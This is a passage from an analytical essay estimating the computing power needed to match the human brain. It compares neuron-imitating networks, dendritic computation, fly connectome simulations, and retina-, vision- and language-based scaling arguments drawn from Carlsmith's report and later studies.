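| Part of the network | Multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|
| First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time points × 128 channels | 5.7 million |
| Other six layers: 6 × 128 channels × 35 time points × 128 channels | 3.4 million |
| Total | 9.2 million |

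Each step is two operations, so one neuron takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and 86 billion neurons take about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses rounder numbers and gets 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his own range.

This is how much computation one kind of network needs to imitate a neuron, and the minimum could be far lower. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because a smaller one might do as well and their training might have missed it. The cell model they imitated may not need more arithmetic than the network. By the count used earlier, 1,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments take about 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, a fifteenth of the network's figure, although the model they imitated has more kinds of ion channel and may need shorter time steps. The network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the cell model, but that may be largely because modern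 hardware is very good at running such networks.

The network may also be able to do things the neuron can't. Carlsmith compares it to a supercomputer that predicts a hurricane but can also do calculations the hurricane can't. Training can adjust every layer of the network, but Beniaguev and colleagues say that learning in the neuron would change only the input weights, while the later layers would stay fixed because they represent the physics of the cell. They suggest testing this directly by teaching a real pyramidal neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates, but Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

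### Smaller networks for the same neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues released their data so that others could look for smaller networks, and Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) soon found some. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* describes their network, whose structure is closer to a neuron's. It has a small set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate, and a small two-layer network that updates them from the synaptic input and their previous values. A second version first adds up neighbouring synapses into branches, so the small network receives 45 branch totals instead of 1,278 separate inputs.

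The table compares these models on the same simulated cell. The FLOP/s figures for all but the first row are rough calculations that assume each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
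| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

A better-designed network therefore reduced the estimate by a factor of more than 1,000 without losing accuracy. Since three years of work on network design can change the 10²¹ FLOP/s figure that much, the figure is hard to treat as a property of the brain.

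The point neuron still did clearly worse, though the training may be partly at fault, because Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted point neurons never reached their firing threshold. They found that a good fit took 10 to 20 memory units and a nonlinear way of combining the inputs, so the simulated cell does more than add. But the smallest adequate model has only about four times as many parameters as the point neuron, a modest increase for including the dendrites.

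Event-driven updating can reduce the figure further, because more than half of the smallest model's parameters are synaptic weights, which a program could skip when no spike arrives. The core that combines the branches and memory units has about 2,250 weights and has to run every millisecond. Running one for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Most neurons aren't pyramidal cells, though. About 16 billion are in the cortex, and most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. If only the cortical neurons need a core like this, the cores take about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

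This figure may be too low. The version with branches works only if the program has data on which synapses are neighbours, which for a real brain means a detailed map of every neuron. Human pyramidal cells also have larger dendrites than rat pyramidal cells. A network that fits a model cell under random input might fail on the more organised input that a real cell receives, or lack some feature of real cells that the model cell left out.

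More recent work applies the approach to other cells. Ghafourpour and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the voltage of detailed models of inhibitory neurons much faster than the usual software (*NOBLE*, 2025). *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the method from single neurons to a whole cell type. The tests of *NOBLE* used steady pulses of injected current and no synaptic input, so they provide little evidence about how dendrites respond to thousands of spikes.

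In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks of leaky memory neurons and divided a fixed number of parameters in different ways between the number of neurons and the complexity of each one. A moderate number of moderately complex neurons did better than many simple ones or a few very complex ones, both at adding spoken digits and at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. With four times the parameters, the best network on the text task went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25. The same pattern appeared when they fixed the amount of computation instead. These networks are tiny compared with a brain, but the result suggests that neurons may be complex because some complexity improves performance with the same resources, which doesn't imply an enormous amount of computation.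 It also suggests that a machine could replace some of that complexity with more units.

### What dendrites can compute

Gidon and colleagues recorded from the dendrites of neurons in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients (*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, 2020). Some dendrites produced unusual calcium-based spikes that were largest when the input was just above the threshold and got smaller as the input increased.

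A branch that behaves like this can compute exclusive-or, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. One input takes the branch just over its threshold, and two take it past the point where it responds well. A unit that adds its inputs and fires above a threshold can't do this, because if either input alone is enough to make it fire, both together must be enough too. Gidon and colleagues recorded the unusual spikes, but they demonstrated the exclusive-or in a model neuron built with the measured response.

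This is good evidence that some human neurons aren't simple summing units, but much weaker evidence that they need a lot of computing power. An artificial network can calculate exclusive-or with two hidden units and an output, and a program can do it even more simply with a response curve that rises and then falls.

Active dendrites also seem to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study that found five to ten times as many spikes in dendrites as in cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic spikes probably serve some function.

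Simple models nevertheless predict a good deal of what neurons do. In a review of experiments on slices of brain tissue, single-compartment models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells. These experiments usually inject current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. Other studies tested simple models against detailed simulations that included dendrites. In a 2003 study, a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variance in a model pyramidal cell's response, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer. In a 2018 study, adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear function was over 90 per cent accurate for lifelike input.

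Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report, gave a reason why dendrites shouldn't add much to the computation a neuron needs. Dendrites form a tree, and most of what they are thought to do is add up the inputs on each branch and apply a nonlinear function to the total. A tree can't have more of these branch points than it has inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 additions and one nonlinear function, which he counts as ten operations, for a total of 1,010. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises the total to 1,120. With a function for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

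The argument assumes that the program processes every input at every time step. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1,000 steps per second, the elevenfold increase gives a ceiling of about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. But an event-driven program does much less work to begin with, so dendrites can multiply that work by far more than eleven. Updating a hundred branches per neuron every millisecond would take nearly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a hundred times Carlsmith's median estimate. Spikes that travel back up the dendrites also complicate the tree structure that the argument assumes, and one of the experts he consulted was sceptical of the argument. Several others thought that a few extra compartments per neuron would be enough. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation is needed to determine when neurons fire.

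### Dettmers's estimate

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, made a well-known case for a high figure, at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, in his 2015 blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning*. He followed a signal through a neuron, from the synapse through the dendrites to the cell body, and matched each stage to an operation in a convolutional network, so he treated each neuron as a convolutional network in its own right. He concluded that machines were unlikely to overtake people this century.

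His figure is close to the one we get by scaling up the seven-layer network, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because both come from describing a neuron as a convolutional network. The later results show that this is a very inefficient way to imitate at least one detailed cell model. If the tree argument holds, it also gives a ceiling at least 100 times lower. Defending the estimate would require showing that dendrites or synapses do something important that the detailed cell models leave out.

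Another reply is that even if the brain needs 10²¹ operations per second, a machine that fast could be built this century. A million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough in theory, though building the machine would be a very large project. A machine that did the brain's tasks in some other way might need far fewer operations.

### Signals that don't cross an ordinary synapse

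The cell models above leave out several features of brains, including gap junctions, neuromodulators, glia and most of the chemistry inside cells. Carlsmith accepts that these processes may matter to what a brain can do, but doubts that modelling them would take as much computation as modelling ordinary spikes, synapses and learning. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the importance of these processes is poorly understood and that only experiments can settle which of them an emulation needs. The two views are compatible, because a process can be essential and still need little computation to model.

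These estimates of what each would add are rough. Their inputs are assumptions chosen to show the scale, because nobody has measured how much detail is needed.

| Process | Modest version (FLOP/s) | Demanding version (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap junctions | 2 × 10¹⁴: one per neuron | 2 × 10¹⁵: ten per neuron |
| Neuromodulators | 10¹⁰: ten substances in each of a million regions | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶: a separate value at every synapse |
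| Glia | 9 × 10¹³: one unit per cell | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷: a separate unit at every synapse |
| Chemistry at synapses | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸: 1,000 operations per spike arrival | 10²⁰ to 10²¹: 1,000 operations every 0.1 milliseconds at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ active synapses |

**Gap junctions** are channels that let current flow directly between two neurons. They are faster than chemical synapses and work all the time, not only when a neuron spikes, so a program has to update them at every time step. The table assumes this takes four operations every millisecond. Ten gap junctions per neuron would roughly triple an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s but barely change one of 10¹⁸. In the adult cortex they mostly connect inhibitory neurons, so the average number may be low. If they are important for keeping groups of neurons in time with each other, that would be a reason to include them in the model, but it wouldn't increase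 the computation they need.

**Neuromodulators** such as dopamine and serotonin often spread through the tissue and act over hundreds of milliseconds to minutes, so a program might need only a few slowly changing numbers for each region. The table assumes ten updates per second. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews models that work this way. They represent changes at receptors by adjusting a few properties of whole populations of neurons, and produce activity like that of wakefulness, anaesthesia and deep sleep. Adding this detail mostly multiplies the computation for each region by a constant. But reproducing the broad rhythms of sleep is much easier than reproducing thought. A few numbers per region may also be too simple, because neurons have many types of receptor for these chemicals, so the same dose can affect neighbouring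 cells differently. The demanding version in the table allows for this and is still within Carlsmith's range.

**Glia** make up most of the brain's non-neuronal cells. They supply neurons with energy, insulate axons and clear away used neurotransmitter. Astrocytes, one type of glia, also respond to nearby activity with calcium signals that usually last for seconds, and may release chemicals that affect synapses. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this release happens in a healthy brain. If each cell acts as one slow unit, glia add almost nothing to the computing power needed. They would add more if an astrocyte's fine branches act separately at each synapse. But the branches are slow, and even ten updates per second at each synapse, with ten operations per update, would come to no more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

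**Molecular processes** inside cells are the hardest to put a limit on. They range from the opening of channels within a millisecond to the production of proteins over hours. Carlsmith starts from the premise that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to others. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave out the rest, including the large share of a cell's chemistry that just keeps it alive.

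This shows that a simplified model could work, but that model might still be complicated. A chess program does billions of operations to output a few characters per move, and a synapse might likewise do a complicated calculation before it changes its strength. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, said that some of his colleagues are interested in the possibility that molecules do much of the brain's computing. Carlsmith also consulted Erik De Schutter, who thought it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness of its synapses in complicated ways. If it doesn't, a program can imitate that randomness with a simple random draw.

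Noise is a good reason to doubt the most extreme estimates, which assume that a simulation must track individual molecules. Molecules constantly jostle one another, and Sandberg argued in 2013 that a brain that depended on such tiny details would behave erratically. His argument doesn't rule out a role for concentrations, which average over many molecules and can be fairly steady.

Some biological detail may exist to make a circuit reliable. About 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move a crab's stomach, and modellers can reproduce those rhythms with single-compartment neurons. In simulations, very different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties give nearly the same rhythm, so the exact values can't matter much to it. But a model that reproduces the normal rhythms may still lack detail that the circuit needs. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that its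 biology also lets it switch smoothly between modes, which most models fail to do.

### Whole-brain models of the fruit fly

Whole-brain models of animals offer a different way to test how much detail matters. If a model made of point neurons with the right wiring behaves like the animal, the missing detail wasn't essential, at least for that behaviour. The fruit fly is the best test case so far because it has a complete connectome and researchers can switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies.

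*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2019) argues that emulating an insect would take both accurate wiring and realistic dendrites, which point neurons lack. It also describes Flysim, an early simulation of the whole fly brain that used more than 20,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and estimated their connections from how close they were to one another. Flysim's activity was more stable and more varied than that of a version with randomised wiring. This shows that the wiring affected the activity, but not that the simulation could reproduce a fly's behaviour.

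Shiu and colleagues went much further in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), modelling the whole adult fly brain with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons connected according to the connectome. The strength of a connection depended on the number of synapses, and the predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. All the neurons had the same electrical properties. The main parameter they had to fit was the effect of a single synapse, which they set so that sweet-taste neurons activated a feeding motor neuron to a realistic degree.

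They then activated taste neurons in the model and looked at which other neurons responded. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar and water in real flies, and neurons that flies need to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and the team confirmed such predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies. With its wiring and fit unchanged, the model also identified a known circuit that makes flies groom their antennae.

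This is impressive for a model without dendrites, gap junctions, neuromodulators or learning. At 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, simulating its neurons takes less than 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which an ordinary computer can supply. The result is probably the best evidence that a brain model can be useful without including most of the biology.

But the tests were of short pathways from sensation to movement, where knowing which neurons excite which may be enough. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those in a real brain. The model also has no internal states, such as hunger, and its synapses don't change, so it can't store a memory of a smell. Fly neurons are much smaller than human pyramidal cells, and many don't produce ordinary spikes, so the result doesn't show whether a model of the human brain could leave out dendrites. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu,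 say that fly models reproduce known circuit dynamics but that brain models in general still mostly omit neuromodulation.

Connecting a brain model to a simulated body, so that its movements change what it senses, is in principle a harder test of the model. Modellers have done this for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Bossard and colleagues describe one such model, BAAIWorm, which combines detailed neurons with a body and surroundings. But the results of such models are easy to overrate. If the software that moves the legs or muscles has already been trained to produce natural movement, the animal will look lifelike even when the brain model contributes only a few commands. A fair test would repeat the run with the brain model's wiring scrambled, and check behaviours that were not used to tune the connection between brain and body.

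The worm also gives a reason not to treat computing power as the main obstacle. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate it, told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour, although its wiring had long been known. Any modern computer could run a model with 302 neurons, but modellers lacked data on how the neurons behave.

### What neuroscientists think

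*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain emulation. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. The respondents did not agree on which physical features someone would have to record to capture a memory, or at what scale of detail.

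The median respondent gave a probability of about 40 per cent that a working emulation could in theory be created from the structure of a preserved brain. The median probability that at least some long-term memories could be extracted from a static picture of a brain was about the same. The median estimates of when emulation would be achieved were around 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for mice and 2125 for humans.

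The majority view on memory fits best with models that track individual neurons and synapses, and less well with models that need the state of every protein. But the survey asked where memories are stored, not how much computation it takes to use them. Someone could believe that synapses store all memories and still think a model needs detailed dendrites to read them.

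## Estimates from comparing parts of the brain with machines

Counting a machine's parts can give a badly wrong estimate of its computing power if we don't know how the machine works. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so that estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

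The functional method starts with a part of the nervous system whose job a program can already do, measures how much computing power the program needs, and divides by that part's share of the brain. If a program that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s does the work of a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain's work should take about 10¹³ FLOP/s. This estimates the computing power needed to match what the brain does, not to emulate how it does it. The result depends on judgements about whether the program does the same job and how much of the brain that job occupies.

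### Moravec's calculation from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons, most of them light-sensitive. Its last layer, made up of ganglion cells, sends signals to the brain along the million or so fibres of the optic nerve. These cells respond to differences in light across a small patch of the image or from one moment to the next. Robot vision programs detect edges and movement in a similar way, and Moravec had worked on robot vision since the early 1970s.

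Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, goes from the retina to the brain in four steps:

1. A vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch of an image.
2. One detection for each of the million fibres takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, which takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
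4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

People stop seeing images as separate at roughly ten per second, although they can still notice flicker at up to about 50 per second. Using 50 would raise the estimate fivefold.

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is only 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepts that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that each do the job of about a thousand neurons without representing them individually. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he says representing every neuron would need more computing power, "maybe a lot". It would also make the programming easier, because someone with good neuron models and a wiring diagram could copy a circuit without working out an efficient way to do its job. So his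 estimate is low partly because it assumes programmers will find efficient methods for the whole brain, as they had for detecting edges.

Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and chess software has improved since. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz won a tournament against strong human players on a mobile phone, examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. The same reasoning applied to Pocket Fritz could give an estimate for the brain thousands of times lower.

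### Networks that predict the retina's signals

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina does several things that Moravec's 100 instructions don't cover. It adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, although its spiking neurons can signal only about a hundredfold range. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash doesn't come, and helps suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

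Carlsmith therefore looked at neural networks trained to predict the signals of ganglion cells. One was a three-layer convolutional network from 2019, trained on recordings from salamanders. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, close to the limit of 0.8 set by the cells' own reliability. The network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, mostly for the first layer, which all the cells share, so the figure per cell depends on how many cells it predicts at once. It needs 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell when predicting ten cells, as in a typical experiment, and about 10⁷ when predicting 2,500, one for each pixel of the input. Carlsmith uses the lower figure, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a human retina with a million ganglion cells. The higher figure would give 2 × 10¹⁵.

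The other was a recurrent network from 2017, trained on recordings from primates, which captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variance. Carlsmith estimates that the network performs about 10⁵ operations every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. If each ganglion cell needs its own network, the retina needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times Moravec's figure.

Some of the difference probably comes from predicting exact spikes instead of just finding edges. But the networks are also likely to be larger than necessary, because nobody designed them to minimise computation. The salamander network processes a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier uses about half as much computing power to recognise objects in ten colour images of 224 by 224 pixels every second, which also involves finding edges.

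### From the retina to the whole brain

To scale up from the retina, we have to decide what to measure. This table gives Carlsmith's results for four ways of comparing the brain with the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's program (calculations per second) | From the convolutional network (FLOP/s) | From the recurrent network (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
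| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The choice among the four bases can change the estimate by a factor of up to 1,000, and the choice of retina model can change it by a factor of 100,000.

In the 1980s Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by neuron count and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate to 10¹⁴. Anders Sandberg preferred neuron counts because the retina and the brain are built so differently. In the early 1970s, Moravec had compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got only 10¹². He thought a project on the scale of Apollo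 could build a machine that fast in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

Sources disagree even about the size of the retina. Moravec puts its area at less than one square centimetre, another source that Carlsmith cites puts it at 25, and anatomists usually give about 11. If the area is about 11 square centimetres and the thickness is 0.16 millimetres, the brain is about 8,500 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's estimate falls to just under 10¹³.

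Each of the other bases for comparison has a problem. A neuron count compares two unusual populations, because most of the retina's neurons are light-sensitive cells and most of the brain's are the tiny granule cells of the cerebellum. Synapses seem a better guide to the amount of signal processing, but Carlsmith could not find where the figure of a billion synapses in the retina came from. Energy use reflects how active the tissue is, but much of the retina's energy goes to its light-sensitive cells, which have no counterpart in the rest of the brain.

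The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, its neurons have fewer connections, and signals mostly flow through it in one direction, whereas the cortex has many feedback loops. These differences suggest that brain tissue does more computing than the same amount of retina. Moravec argued instead that evolution has packed more computing into the retina than into average nerve tissue because vision is so important to survival. Several retina experts whom Carlsmith asked were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

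He treats the results from the two networks, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as weak evidence that the brain needs more than his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Even that may give them too much weight, because the networks are probably much larger than necessary, as the seven-layer network for a cortical neuron was.

### Image recognition and the visual cortex

The visual cortex is a more typical piece of brain than the retina, but its function is harder to define. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that takes about 10⁹ operations to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. The correct category is among its top five results about 95 per cent of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that speed the classifier needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

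He then has to guess how much of the visual cortex does this job, and how much larger the classifier would have to be to match a person. People recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, cope better with unusual views, and take in finer detail.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Share of whole brain | Increase in computation needed | FLOP/s for whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
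| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith says these inputs are largely made up. A different vision task would also change the result. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in a picture, takes 300 times as many operations per image as the classifier.

The share of the cortex may not be meaningful. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Vision includes judging distances, predicting movement and noticing what can be picked up, and the same neurons may contribute to all of these. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze.

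He takes the results as weak evidence that his range isn't far too low. To get an estimate well above 10¹⁷, we would have to assume that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the work of a program that could replace 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex.

### Speech, translation and language

Drexler applied the same method to speech and translation. He estimated that Baidu's speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, which could transcribe English and Mandarin about as well as a person, needed around 10⁹ FLOP/s. If the brain uses at least 0.1 per cent of its capacity for the same task, the whole brain needs at most 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence per second. If that task takes 1 per cent of the brain's capacity, the whole brain needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Kurzweil had earlier made a similar estimate from a program that located sounds.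 The program used 10¹¹ calculations per second to do the work of about 0.1 per cent of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

The shares of the brain used for each task are guesses, but they could be far too high without changing Drexler's conclusion that the brain needs less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The speech comparison would give 10¹⁵ only if transcription occupied just a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons, and the translation comparison only if translation occupied about 9 million.

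It is less clear that these tasks are typical of what the brain does. A person transcribing a conversation also understands it, remembers some of it and notices if the speaker is upset. The method can also only use tasks that machines already do well, and these probably need the least computing power. Drexler's examples date from before 2019, when machines did far fewer of the things people do.

Large language models allow a broader comparison. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and needs about 10¹² FLOP/s to produce text at the speed of speech. If language uses a tenth of the brain, the whole brain would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s by this comparison, in line with Drexler's figures.

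Some people who expect human-level AI soon compare training compute instead, and treat growing up as the brain's training. A brain that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second performs about 10²⁵ in 30 years. If a tenth of those are for language, that is 10²⁴. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, took about 6 × 10²³. These models had mastered grammar and much of the meaning of words, but were weaker at long-term memory and reasoning, which in people depend on other parts of the brain. On this view, a language model and the language areas of the cortex end up with similar abilities because training them took similar amounts of computation.

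This isn't an independent estimate of the brain's computing power, because the 10¹⁶ comes from counting synapses and spikes. With Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second and one operation for each, the language areas would perform only 10²¹ to 10²³ operations in 30 years, and GPT-3's training would have taken 3 to 300 times as many. GPT-3 also learned very differently from people. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), probably hundreds of times as much language as a person meets in 30 years, while people learn language along with sights, actions and other people's reactions.

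### Similar activity and similar computation

Researchers also compare the internal activity of networks and brains. They show the same pictures to a network and an animal, then test whether a simple formula can predict the activity of the animal's neurons from that of the network's units. In a 2014 study, a network trained to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variance (the part that isn't noise) in a late stage of the monkey visual system. In 2019, another such network explained 51.6 per cent in the monkey's primary visual cortex.

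These results don't show how much of the cortex's work a network does, because networks of very different sizes can predict the same neurons almost equally well. In the 2019 study, a network with only three layers, trained directly on the recordings, explained 49.8 per cent. The figures also leave out most of the neurons' activity. Only about half of the recorded neurons responded to the pictures consistently enough for the researchers to include them, and the pictures accounted for an average of about 28 per cent of the variance in those neurons. Multiplying these three fractions suggests that the network explained only about 7 per cent of the variance across all the neurons.

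Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. The network could then predict responses to kinds of images it hadn't trained on, and needed little extra data to do the same for new mice. This is useful for studying the cortex, but predicting the responses well doesn't show how much computation it takes to produce them.

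Larger and more capable networks do not always match brain activity more closely, though we would expect them to if similar activity meant similar computation. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) tested more than 600 vision models in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. As the models grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their ability to predict neural activity levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues found something similar for language in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). How well a model predicted activity in the brain's language areas mostly followed how well it handled grammar, which it learned early in training, and was less closely related to the reasoning and world knowledge it learned later.

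A network can also predict brain activity for uninteresting reasons. Any system that processes natural images efficiently is likely to detect edges, whatever it does with them afterwards. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording pointed out to Carlsmith that you could explain half the variance in the activity of a computer's transistors just by knowing that the computer is off at night.

Similar performance is also a poor guide to the amount of computation. Multiplying two large numbers takes a computer one operation, but occupies a great many of a person's neurons for minutes. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test, since brains evolved to do that rather than multiply. Even so, the brain might use far more computation than a program that recognises objects equally well, because its neurons are slow and unreliable, or it might be doing other useful work at the same time.

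### What the senses send to the brain

The senses are a small part of the nervous system, but they process a lot of information before sending it to the brain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each retina takes in 36 billion bits per second and sends 20 million to the brain. With a million fibres in the optic nerve, that is 20 bits per second per fibre. The table's figures for the other senses are based on the same rate per fibre, so they are rough.

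| Sense | Fibres to the brain | Data rate at 20 bits per second per fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Sight (both eyes) | 2 million | 40 million bits per second |
| Hearing (both ears) | 60,000 | 1.2 million bits per second |
| Touch (whole body) | about 230,000 | 4.6 million bits per second |
| Smell | about 10 million | 200 million bits per second |

Auditory fibres can fire hundreds of times per second, so 20 bits may be too low for them. But a stereo CD, which holds nearly everything most people can hear, plays at 1.4 million bits per second, so the total for hearing is probably about right. The figure for touch is closer to a maximum, because most of the skin detects no change most of the time.

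The figure for smell is far too high. People have only about 400 working types of smell receptor, and all the cells of one type carry much the same message. Thousands of copies of each message make the signal more reliable, but they don't provide thousands of times as much information. If each type delivers five bits per sniff and a person sniffs once a second, smell provides about 2,000 bits per second.

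Much of the ear's processing is mechanical. The cochlea is a fluid-filled tube containing a membrane that vibrates at different places for different frequencies, so it separates a sound into its component frequencies before any neuron fires. Outer hair cells amplify faint sounds much more than loud ones, which compresses a very wide range of loudness into one that nerve fibres can signal. About 3,500 inner hair cells in each ear then turn the vibrations into nerve signals. The skin also filters what it senses, because some of its receptors respond to steady pressure and others only to vibration or stretching.

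### Computing power for the sense organs and a body

A program can model each inner hair cell as a filter tuned to one frequency. The table uses 40,000 updates per second for each filter, with 20 operations per update. It uses 1,000 updates per second for each touch fibre and ten per second for each smell receptor cell, with ten operations per update for both. These figures are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

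| Part | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Both retinas, edges and movement only | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Both retinas, predicting every fibre's spikes | 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Both cochleas | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Touch | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Smell | 10⁹ |

On any consistent estimate, both retinas together need at most about 0.2 per cent as much computing power as the brain, because every basis for scaling makes the brain at least 1,000 times as large as one retina. With Moravec's figure for the retina, all the sense organs together need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of what the brain needs if that is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The highest retina figure is inconsistent with 10¹⁵ for the brain, because the networks behind it imply at least 10¹⁶. Combining the two would make the retinas alone need a fifth as much as the brain.

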